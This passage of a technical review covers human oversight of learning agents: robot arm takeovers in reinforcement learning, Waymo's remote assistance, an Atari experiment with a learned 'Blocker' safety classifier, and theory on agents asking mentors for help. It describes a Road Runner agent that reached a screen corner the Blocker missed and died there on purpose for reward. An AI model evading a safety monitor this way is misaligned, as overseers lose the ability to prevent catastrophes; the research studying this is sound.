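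A test of the method used four real arms and two people, who were told to go opposite ways round the obstacle whenever both paths were equally long. Over 150 steps, the arms reached the target 36.3 times on average, compared with 7.0 for an interactive method that learns a single action and 20.3 for the energy method without takeovers. Both the takeovers and the new way of representing actions therefore helped, but the latter apparently contributed more. Collisions remained common, and people had to reset a cube 37 times, slightly more often than the arms reached the target. The method is also slow, since a policy of this kind takes 82 times as much computing time to choose an action.

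The disagreement in this test was easy to handle because both supervisors were competent and either direction worked. If one supervisor had a bad habit, a policy that keeps both options open would keep that habit too. Datta and colleagues assume that all supervisors are nearly optimal and leave less capable ones to future work.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies already have small teams of people who help large fleets on public roads. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how these teams work. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*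 (2026), half of these people work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

That is about 43 cars per person on duty. Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for every 34 rides. So remote assistance takes at most about a minute and three quarters of staff time per ride on average, including time spent waiting for requests. The figure leaves out other workers who keep the service running, such as mechanics and depot staff.

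One person can cover so many cars mainly because they advise the cars rather than drive them. In its letter to the senator, Waymo says that its human agents do not watch cars continuously. When a situation is ambiguous, the car sends a question, the next available person answers, usually within seconds, and the car decides whether to use the answer. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get past an obstacle. The car keeps driving while it waits, and it resolves the vast majority of questions itself before anyone replies. The fan-out formula therefore fits these cars poorly, because it treats an agent as stuck until someone helps it.

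Remote driving is a takeover, and it depends much more on a fast connection than giving advice does. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from abroad, which matters little for advice about a blocked lane but would be uncomfortably long for steering. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. Tesla is more permissive and, according to its letter, lets staff drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) describes Waymo's staff as steering cars remotely too, which contradicts the company's account.

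Bad advice can cause harm even when the car is able to reject it. Every company assured the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions, but the senator's office points to a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. Parasuraman and Manzey describe people making the same error of following bad advice.

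None of the seven companies would disclose how often people step in, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's 70 people are mostly waiting or mostly busy. By October 2026 Waymo's fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 cars, and Stumpf reports a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of people to cars, a fleet that size would need about 470 people on duty. Waymo expects to need proportionally fewer, because its cars send fewer requests for help per mile as the software improves.

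A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed what happens when many cars need an answer at once. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that the late answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Each request was probably reasonable on its own. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software.

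The simple model of the queue also leaves out the possibility that cars block one another. Images from that day show some stalled robotaxis blocking others. According to a commentary by Stanford CIS, clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as a separate case. A good allocation rule would have to account for which cars are blocking others.

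Zoox, another robotaxi company, limits the load on its remote staff instead. According to its reply to the senator, it monitors in real time how busy they are, and brings in more staff or makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. That should work for a busy Friday evening, but it may not be enough in a sudden blackout, because the cars that need help are already on the road.

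## Whether the need for intervention falls as the agent learns

Like Waymo, people who train robots hope that the need for help will fall over time. Ai and colleagues found that takeovers per episode fell by about 63% over four rounds of correction. The fall has been steeper, in some experiments to zero, for robots that learn from reward as well as corrections.

### Takeovers inside reinforcement learning

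Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms with a method called HIL-SERL. For each task, an operator first steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. A classifier trained on these examples provides a positive reward when the task is finished and zero otherwise. The operator also demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.

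After that the robot practises while the operator watches and uses a 3D mouse to take over when the robot gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from. The program keeps two stores of experience. One holds everything that happens during practice, and the other holds only the demonstrations and takeovers. Half of every training batch comes from each store, so the corrections keep their influence on training even when the robot's own steps vastly outnumber them.

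HG-DAgger would copy these corrections, but HIL-SERL learns only from their results. It estimates how much reward each action leads to and favours those with higher estimates. A clumsy correction can still lead the robot to a reward, and the robot can then find a quicker way there.

The trained policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of twelve tasks, such as inserting a memory card and fitting a car dashboard, and in all ten attempts at assembling a whole IKEA shelf. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for the timing belt task, which took six hours. Policies trained to imitate people, mostly through HG-DAgger with a matched number of corrections, had an average success rate of 49.7%.

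The operator's share of the steps, averaged over the last 20 episodes, fell to 0% on the tasks that Luo and colleagues plotted, but it didn't fall consistently with HG-DAgger. A robot that learns by copying people improves mainly where somebody has corrected it and picks up that person's inconsistencies, while one that learns from reward also learns from all the attempts in which nobody intervened.

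Live corrections still mattered on most of the tasks where the group tried leaving them out. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot succeeded in 48% of attempts on the memory card task and none on the dashboard task, but it reached 100% at flipping an object in a pan. For whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, which is too fast for anyone to correct, the group used 30 demonstrations and no live corrections.

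### Making each takeover count for more

Luo and colleagues warn operators not to keep steering the robot until it succeeds, because the learner then overestimates how well it is doing. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem. When a person rescues a robot that has wandered off and the attempt succeeds, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the wandering too. The paper's method, PACT, uses a small model of task progress to find the bad stretch before the takeover. It lowers the value of that stretch if the learner still rates the robot's action above the person's.

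On five real tasks, PACT's policies succeeded in 82.5% of attempts and HIL-SERL's in 58.0%. A person controlled 32.3% of the training steps with PACT and 47.1% with HIL-SERL. On the hardest task, moving a component from one peg to another, a person still controlled 47.2% of the steps with PACT.

These percentages are averages over the whole of training, whereas the 0% in the 2024 paper is the rate at the end. A rate that falls steadily from 100% to zero averages 50%, so an average of 47.1% doesn't by itself contradict the earlier result. The success rates are harder to reconcile, since HIL-SERL reached only 10% on the peg task after more than two hours.

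Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, start from a policy that already imitates 20 demonstrations. They leave that policy unchanged and train a second one that only adjusts it:

action = imitation policy's action + learned adjustment

The adjustment starts at zero, so the robot starts out as good as the imitation policy. Each time a person takes over, the difference between their action and the imitation policy's action becomes the target for the adjustment, and the three steps before the takeover receive a penalty.

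The robot had to put a peg in a hole. In the easy version, the peg was tilted by up to 15 degrees, and the share of steps taken by the person approached zero as the policy reached 100% success, after about eight minutes. In the hard version, the peg was tilted by up to 25 degrees and the gripper's angle varied too. The person had to help for longer, and the policy finished at 96% success. The need for help fell in both versions, but more slowly when the angles varied more.

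### Handing the corrections to a program

Most takeovers rescue a robot that is in no danger but is getting nowhere, according to Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*. That fits what Teegavarapu and colleagues found about people, who tend to step in when progress has stalled. UniIntervene tries to do the same automatically. From recorded successes and failures, it learns an estimate V of how far the task has progressed, between 0 and 1, and computes

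risk = (1 − V) · Σ 0.9ⁱ · (0.005 − progress made i steps ago)

over the last eight steps. The risk is high when V has kept growing by less than 0.005 per step and the goal is still far away. The program then looks up a similar moment from earlier training, retrieves a better state that the robot reached afterwards, and steers towards it. Eight steps is close to the nine that best fitted the human supervisors' behaviour.

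AutoSERL, the system Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, uses simpler rules. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from a demonstrated path, AutoSERL guides it to a point further along. If the gripper gets stuck near the object, AutoSERL moves it back to a preset recovery point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten of these interventions, AutoSERL stops intervening for good. When the researchers kept the interventions on while training a robot to open a drawer, performance peaked and then got worse.

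Neither system adjusts its way of helping to how good the policy has become. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, from the same laboratory as UniIntervene, therefore train a scheduler alongside the policy. Every so often, the scheduler chooses who controls the robot for the next stretch:

- the policy itself
- a trajectory correction, which steers the gripper to a reachable point on a successful demonstration
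- a programmed routine made of steps such as moving, gripping and holding, which relies on estimates of where the objects are

The scheduler learns how valuable each option is in the current situation and normally picks the best one available. For each choice it receives

task reward − fee for calling help − charge for the time taken

The policy costs no fee, so the scheduler comes to prefer it once it does about as well as the alternatives.

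Early in training, the routine works and the policy doesn't, so the scheduler could keep choosing the routine. The policy would then get little practice, and the scheduler wouldn't detect any improvement. The program therefore forces the robot to act without help for a stretch from time to time. The policy passes this test if it completes the task or makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far. Several passes in a row lengthen the next unassisted stretch, while straying or a safety stop shortens it. Lin and colleagues kept these tests in every version that had a scheduler, so their experiments don't show how much the tests contribute.

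The study compared four methods on five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. The figures are averages over the tasks, with 60 test attempts per task.

| Method | Success without human help | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

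The USB task took 18,000 steps, or 29 minutes, with UniIntervene++, and a person controlled 0.96% of those steps, or about 17 seconds. At HIL-SERL's intervention rate on the same task, a person would have to steer for 15 minutes of a run that long.

The robot needed about as much help with UniIntervene++ as with HIL-SERL. A person or a program corrected it during 56.04% of training steps with UniIntervene++, compared with 54.03% with HIL-SERL, where all the help came from a person. The amount of help did fall within a training run. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% while its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%.

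### One baseline, seven results

A comparison like this depends on how well the researchers ran their rivals' methods. HIL-SERL is the usual baseline, and its results vary widely across papers. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Tsinghua University, reports the lowest, while the group's own method reached 92% to 100% on five tasks.

| Who ran HIL-SERL | Number of tasks | Lowest and highest success | Average success |
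|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, who invented it | 12 | 100% on all | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues, AutoSERL | 6 | 100% on all | 100% |
| Lin and colleagues, UniIntervene++ | 5 | 75% to 90% | 84% |
| Deng and colleagues, UniIntervene | 5 | 60% to 90% | 81% |
| Liu and colleagues, PACT | 5 | 10% to 85% | 58% |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues, Res-HIL | 5 | 0% to 100% | 56% |
| Luo and colleagues, ReF-HIL | 5 | 0% to 17% | 5% |

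Differences between the tasks explain some of this. HIL-SERL never managed to insert a plug at Tsinghua, yet in the AutoSERL experiments it learned to do so perfectly in eight minutes. The Tsinghua robot had to pick the plug up from a table and started from random positions, while the robot in the AutoSERL experiments already held the plug and always started from the same arrangement.

The ranking of methods also changes. HG-DAgger did better than HIL-SERL on all five Tsinghua tasks, whereas the HIL-SERL paper found the reverse. Perhaps HIL-SERL depends on setup details that are hard to reproduce, or perhaps a group puts more effort into tuning its own method than somebody else's.

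Even the same laboratory can report different figures for the same method. In the June paper on UniIntervene, a person controlled 30.5% of HIL-SERL's training steps on wiping a whiteboard. In the October paper on UniIntervene++, the figure was 63.11% for a task of the same name, although the final success rate was 85% in both papers. UniIntervene's intervention rates did not change between the papers, at 10.9% for wiping the whiteboard and 15.8% for inserting a tube. The laboratory may have reused the UniIntervene training runs from the June paper but run HIL-SERL again for the October one.

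HIL-SERL is human-gated, so its intervention rate depends on the operator's patience as well as on how often the robot needs help. A more impatient operator would intervene more often, making the gap between HIL-SERL and the automated methods look larger than it is. The gap is so wide that some of it is surely real, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

### Where the work went

Much of the human work moved to before training. Somebody had to write UniIntervene++'s programmed routine for each task and set up the system that estimates where the objects are. When Lin and colleagues removed the routine, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested, the same as for a robot that got no help. Without the trajectory correction, success fell to about half.

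The scheduler mattered less. With the three options picked at random, with fixed odds, the policy reached 75% on the ring task and 80% on the towel, compared with 88% and 85% with the learned scheduler. Much of the reduction in human effort therefore comes from a program that can already do a good part of the task. Neither comparison includes that program running on its own, so it's hard to tell how much better the policy it helped to train is.

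The other methods also need preparation. UniIntervene's memory contains 120 to 240 recovery targets per task, which Deng and colleagues extracted from earlier training runs. AutoSERL needs a person to choose the recovery points and to mark each attempt as a success or failure. ReF-HIL's operators also mark the states from which the robot can't recover. On some HIL-SERL tasks, people put the objects back by hand between attempts.

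Iavorskaia and colleagues report how long their demonstrations took, so the total human time in the Res-HIL experiments can be roughly estimated. One hundred demonstrations of routing a cable around a post and plugging it in took about 60 minutes. At that pace, the 20 demonstrations that Res-HIL needs would take 12 minutes, and 45 minutes of supervised training brings the total to 57, almost the same as for the 100 demonstrations. With three cameras, Res-HIL finished with 100% success, compared with 92% for plain copying of the 100 demonstrations. Res-HIL had already reached 92% after ten minutes of training, or about 22 minutes of total human time, so the corrections saved time on this task only if the operator stopped at that point. On the hard peg task, full training took more human time than 100 demonstrations (51 minutes against 30), but it also raised success from 60% to 96%.

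A person also has to be present during training, because UniIntervene++ keeps a human override for safety. People used the override mainly early on, when the policy could still get into unsafe states. On the USB task, a person would have to watch for 29 minutes to steer for 17 seconds.

### When the supervisor can leave

The supervisor can leave once there is good evidence that the robot fails rarely enough without them. Suppose that a policy fails in a fraction p of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The probability of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

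(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show that a robot fails in less than 1% of attempts, one therefore needs about 300 attempts without a single failure.

By this rule, 100 attempts per task without a failure in HIL-SERL show that each policy fails less than 3% of the time, and 50 in AutoSERL show that each fails less than 6% of the time. The approximation is too pessimistic for small n, but even the exact formula allows a failure rate of up to 26% after the ten successful IKEA shelf assemblies. An intervention rate of zero over the last 20 episodes is also weak evidence, since the robot could still need help in as many as one in seven episodes.

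Three hundred attempts are practical when each takes a few seconds. HIL-SERL's policies averaged 5.4 seconds, so the test would take 27 minutes plus the time needed to put things back. But a policy has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A policy that fails in 0.5% of attempts, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. If one attempt fails, the test needs about 470 attempts in total.

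All the attempts must come from the same policy. HIL-SERL keeps updating the robot's policy during training, so 300 clean attempts from an afternoon of training belong to many different policies. The researchers have to stop the learning before they count, and if they train the policy further, the count starts again. Further training usually helps, but the drawer-opening robot got worse with more training because its automatic help stayed on. A company that wants its robots to keep learning could let a tested version work alone while it trains the next one under supervision.

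The count also restarts when the task changes, for example when the parts come from a new supplier or somebody moves a camera. It covers only the situations tested. AutoSERL's main tests used a fixed arrangement of objects, so 50 successes there are little evidence of how well the robot would do with the socket somewhere else. Any attempt in which the supervisor stepped in has to count as a failure, because nobody knows how it would have ended without help.

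Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. In one of the Res-HIL tasks, the robot had to fit a lid into an opening, one edge first, to avoid damaging the parts. HIL-SERL's policy sometimes pushed the lid straight through. Iavorskaia and colleagues counted these attempts as failures and reported 84% success. If they had checked only whether the lid was in place, they would have reported 100%, and the supervisor might have stopped monitoring the robot.

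The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does. One badly folded towel in a hundred may be fine. If the limit is one failure in a million attempts, the rule requires three million attempts without a failure, which at 5.4 seconds each would take a robot more than six months of continuous work. If even one failure would be unacceptable, no number of successful attempts is enough by itself.

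## What it takes to prevent every catastrophe

When a single failure is unacceptable, testing the finished policy is too late, because the agent may already have done the damage while it was learning. Somebody has to stop every catastrophic action before the agent takes it, from the first step of training. Saunders and colleagues tried this in their Atari experiment and worked out how much human time it would take on harder tasks. Researchers have since studied in theory whether an agent could stay safe by calling for help only occasionally.

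### From a person to a classifier

The researchers used about four hours of a person's blocking decisions to train an image classifier, which they call the Blocker. It uses the screen image and the agent's proposed action to estimate whether the person would have blocked that action. The Blocker then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full game speed.

Blocking a harmless action may slow the agent's learning a little, but allowing even one catastrophic action means the Blocker has failed. The researchers therefore made it block anything even slightly suspicious, and relaxed this only as far as the agent needed to learn the game.

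Losing at Atari harms nobody, so they had to declare certain outcomes catastrophic:

- in *Pong*, the agent's paddle enters a strip at the bottom of the screen
- in *Space Invaders*, the agent shoots its own defensive barriers
- in *Road Runner*, the agent loses a life on Level 1, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker in place, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. The *Pong* Blocker also worked with agents that weren't used to train it, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden strip. So for a task this simple, a few hours of human oversight can protect many agents.

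But the Blocker has to stay on permanently. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but had no Blocker once the person left. These agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. An agent that has mastered *Pong* rarely goes near the strip, so it rarely encounters the penalty, and further training makes it forget what it learned. Even after mastering the game, an agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten, and it attempted about one catastrophe every 80 games. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose its most probable action.

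### A new way to die

*Road Runner* was harder, partly because the agent could gain from a catastrophe, whereas a *Pong* agent gains nothing by entering the strip. If the *Road Runner* agent dies at the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1, where it earns points more easily than on Level 2.

An early version of the *Road Runner* Blocker kept deaths low for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent started running along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it waited for the Coyote to kill it. This position looks different from the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to intervene. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent got past the Blocker without needing to know anything about it, because it tried many things at random and the reward reinforced one that the Blocker had failed to stop.

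The researchers then spent twenty minutes correcting labels that the person had got wrong in the 20,000 frames of training data. Some of the errors were easy to find, since the researchers could look for frames on which the Blocker's label differed from the person's. Retraining the Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without any oversight. Label errors are especially harmful here because the data contain so few catastrophes that each missed one matters.

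A rate of 0.0001 still means one death in 10,000 frames, or 1,600 deaths over another 16 million frames. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further rounds of labelling as the agent's behaviour changes. But by then the agent may be making few mistakes, which would make the person's time much less productive.

### The price of an example

The human time needed to train a Blocker is

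cost = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In *Pong*, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker learned from 120 of them:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 s ≈ 4.4 hours

After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the strip, and only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempted catastrophe. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this good, the same 120 examples would have taken

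0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s ≈ 111 days

Teaching a program to keep a paddle out of a strip takes 111 days of watching around the clock, or 67 forty-hour weeks.

If the agent attempts a catastrophe with probability q at each step, the supervisor must watch 1/q steps, on average, to see one attempt. Halving that probability doubles the number of steps the supervisor must watch for each example. As the agent becomes more competent, it therefore gets harder to train the program that is supposed to take over from the supervisor.

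Showing that attempted catastrophes are rare takes less time than collecting examples of them. By the rule 3/p, about 300,000 observations without an attempt are enough to show that the rate is below one in 100,000, which takes 67 hours at 0.8 seconds per observation. Collecting 120 examples at a rate of one in 100,000 takes forty times as long.

The formula also assumes that the person never misses a catastrophic action. The beginner at *Pong* attempted one about every two minutes, but the competent agent would attempt one only every 22 hours. If the person overlooked a quarter of these attempts, as Mackworth's volunteers did with the pointer's jumps after the first half hour, recording 120 examples would take 148 days, and another 40 catastrophic actions would enter the data labeled "safe".

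Saunders and colleagues collected their examples early, while the agent was still clumsy, but a beginner's mistakes may not resemble an expert's. The *Road Runner* agent, for example, discovered its corner only late in training. Some dangers also lie further into a task. In all three games the catastrophes were possible from the start, whereas in *Montezuma's Revenge*, another Atari game, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from. Even at a tenth of a second per frame, which the researchers regard as the limit of human speed, watching those frames would take about 2,800 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, and at the pace of the *Pong* experiment it would take more than ten years.

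Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the human labor required. A classifier might learn from fewer examples, perhaps if the person also explained what made an action catastrophic. An agent could seek out catastrophes so that the person doesn't have to wait for them, or it could learn how its world works in safe regions and predict the dangers elsewhere. Agents that learn faster would see the whole game sooner, but they would also stop making useful mistakes sooner. The person could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger, as long as something reliably calls them back in time.

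### Catastrophes that begin earlier

Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that a person can avert at the last moment, which they call *locally avoidable*. In *Pong*, the paddle can move up just before it enters the strip. If losing a point had counted as a catastrophe, it would have been much harder to prevent. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, it is often too late to save the point, and the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. A supervisor would need a lot of skill to recognise that mistake at the time. Driving involves both kinds of danger, since a car can often brake in front of an obstacle but can't always recover from entering a bend too fast.

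In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) add that a human mentor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never choose that sequence. For example, someone who drives safely by habit may not notice that an unfamiliar manoeuvre is about to go wrong.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, tried to prevent these earlier mistakes without giving the person more work. The person labels only catastrophes. One set of networks learns to recognise them, and another learns to predict how the world responds to the agent's actions. Before each real action, the program simulates the next several steps. If they would probably lead to a catastrophe, a planner chooses a different action.

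In one of their simulated tasks, a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In the easy version the puck can stop in one step, but in the hard version it needs 13 steps to brake from full speed. Xu and colleagues adapted the Atari method to these tasks and gave it the same planner. The adapted method handled the easy version but not the hard one, because it noticed the danger only when the puck could no longer stop in time. Looking ahead brought catastrophes close to zero in both versions, which is still short of the original goal. The designers also have to know how far ahead the program should look, and its predictions have to be accurate that far ahead.

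The human labelling took about three hours for the puck and for a simulated arm, and about five for a four-legged walker. Xu and colleagues kept it short by making catastrophes more frequent. They hid the penalty from the agent during this phase so that it didn't learn to avoid the obstacle, and sometimes started it right beside the obstacle. This does no harm in a simulator, but with a real machine, preventing a catastrophe after each such start would depend on the person reacting in time.

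### Why occasional questions can fail

A person who takes breaks depends on the agent to ask for help at the right moments. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how rarely an agent can ask and still be safe.

In the model, an agent faces T situations one after another. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that probability. Multiplying the probabilities for the actions taken gives the chance of getting through all T situations without a catastrophe. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance minus its own.

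Small risks add up over a long task. If each step carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving a million steps is 37%. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero, but here the total loss must shrink towards zero as the task gets longer.

Without further assumptions, no agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often can avoid catastrophe in every task. For any such agent, Plaut and colleagues can construct a task in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe if the task is long enough.

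Each situation in this task is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The range is divided into f equal sections, and in each section a coin toss decides which action is perfectly safe. The other action is safe at the section's edges but slightly risky in the middle, where its chance of avoiding catastrophe drops to 1 − L/(2f). L limits how quickly the risk can change between similar situations. Because both actions are safe at the edges, each section can have its own coin toss without exceeding this limit, so the agent can't use the mentor's answer in one section to work out which action is perfectly safe in the next.

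If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them and guesses wrong half the time. Suppose that T is a million, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a task with 10,000 sections. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, so it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. The average risk of a wrong action is 1/(4f), or one in 40,000. The chance of getting through is therefore about

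e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25)

or one in 77,000. An agent that asked 10,000 questions could learn the right answer for every section of this task. But in a task with 100,000 sections it would still have only about a one-in-three chance. The sections can't be made arbitrarily narrow, because a wrong action then carries almost no risk. There have to be more sections than questions but fewer than steps, and an agent that asks ever more rarely leaves room for such a number.

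This is a worst case because the mentor's rule is a list of unrelated coin tosses, with no pattern to learn. By contrast, a driver brakes or a surgeon cuts for reasons that apply to many situations.

### A mentor whose rule can be learned

Plaut and colleagues show that both the risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question can approach zero under two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's rule comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples when mistakes are harmless. Formally, the class must have a finite VC or Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how many arbitrary patterns of answers it can fit. In the VC case, the situations also mustn't concentrate too heavily on a few special points. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" are such a class, because the agent only has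 to learn the distance.

The mentor's advice also has to transfer between similar situations. If the agent uses the advice for situation x′ in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe can change by at most L times the distance between the two situations. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for an otherwise similar spot of 3.1 mm.

The agent keeps candidate rules and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. At most steps it follows one of them. It asks the mentor at random moments to find out which rules are right. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every stored situation in which the mentor chose the action the agent now proposes.

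The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each one can be. If n numbers describe a situation, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

mistakes = T^(1/(2n+1))

extra risk per mistake = T^(−2/(2n+1))

total extra risk = T^(−1/(2n+1))

questions = T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

An agent with a longer task ahead makes more mistakes in total, but it also requires closer matches, so each mistake carries less risk. The total risk falls because the risk per mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows.

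In Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the same group reduces the number of questions to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), with a slightly weaker limit on the extra risk, T^(−1/(2n+2)). For a million steps, the formulas give:

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Questions, 2024 | Extra risk, 2024 | Questions, 2025 | Extra risk, 2025 |
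|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 251,000 | 6% | 100,000 | 10% |
| 7 | 631,000 | 40% | 422,000 | 42% |
| 10 | 720,000 | 52% | 534,000 | 53% |

The table gives worst-case upper limits, and the missing constants could shift them a great deal, so it does not predict how often a real agent would have to ask. It does show how quickly the guarantee weakens as the number of inputs grows. The driving policy in the HG-DAgger experiments received seven numbers, and for seven inputs the limit on asking is more than 40% of steps under either method. Camera images contain thousands of numbers, but the limit depends on how many of them the agent needs to judge which situations are alike.

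Even the most favourable row may not save much human time. If a question takes the mentor as long as ten of the agent's steps, answering 100,000 questions takes as long as watching the whole million-step run. Answering 32,000 would take about a third of that time.

The 2025 paper gives several reasons why practice could be better or worse than the formulas. The agent starts without any data, and the initial demonstrations most robots get could reduce the questions considerably. But the guarantee requires the agent to observe its situation completely and to measure the distance between situations perfectly, and real novelty detectors make mistakes.

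### Ending up in the wrong place

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations. This can make an agent look better than it is when an early mistake had lasting consequences. For example, a robot that has driven into a ditch may do exactly what the mentor would do there, even though the mentor wouldn't have driven into the ditch.

The 2025 paper removes this flaw by starting the mentor and the agent in the same place and comparing their total rewards. The agent is never reset. Plaut and colleagues prove that its shortfall grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. The number of questions follows the same formula as before. The proof treats any action that leads to worse future situations than the mentor's action as a kind of catastrophe. An agent that reliably avoids catastrophes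 in this broad sense will stay in situations about as good as the mentor's.

The paper describes this as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can earn a high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown environment where mistakes may be permanent. But with n = 10 and a million steps, the shortfall could reach 534,000 out of a maximum reward of a million.

### Agents that expect the worst

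An agent can also decide when to ask without measuring distances. Cohen and Hutter describe one that considers many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it learns. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to at least β, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. It hands over to the mentor if every plan has a worst case of zero, or if a random check suggests that the mentor could do clearly better.

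Suppose some event E has never happened. One possible model fits everything the agent has seen but predicts zero reward forever once E occurs. If β is high enough, this model stays in the set, so any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero, and the agent either chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to know what E is, so this method is much more general than a Blocker trained on examples. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

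However, β may have to be extremely close to 1. If the model with the bad ending starts with a probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter also can't say how fast the questions become rarer, and no computer could run the agent in its general form.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design and adds a rate. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as −L is possible, so once it is used to good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from anything unprecedented. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also act for random stretches so that the agent can learn from them. A mentor only needs to know a safe action, whereas the person in the Atari experiment had to recognise every catastrophic one.

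Over T steps, the number of steps under a mentor's control grows roughly as T^(2/3), regardless of how many numbers describe a situation. Without constants and logarithmic factors, that would be 10,000 steps out of a million, but those factors matter here. If the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step, the formulas in the paper imply that, around the millionth step, each random stretch lasts about 230 steps and the agent then acts alone for about 100. Mentors are therefore in control about 70% of the time at that point. Their share doesn't fall to about 4% until around the trillionth step.

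Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent acting on its own will never be the first to cause an event that a short program can recognise. But the required L doubles with every additional bit in the program's length. For a 100-bit program, L has to exceed 10³⁰, and the proven limit on the number of safety calls grows in proportion to L. That limit is finite, but it is too large to be useful for estimating how much of a person's working day the calls would take.

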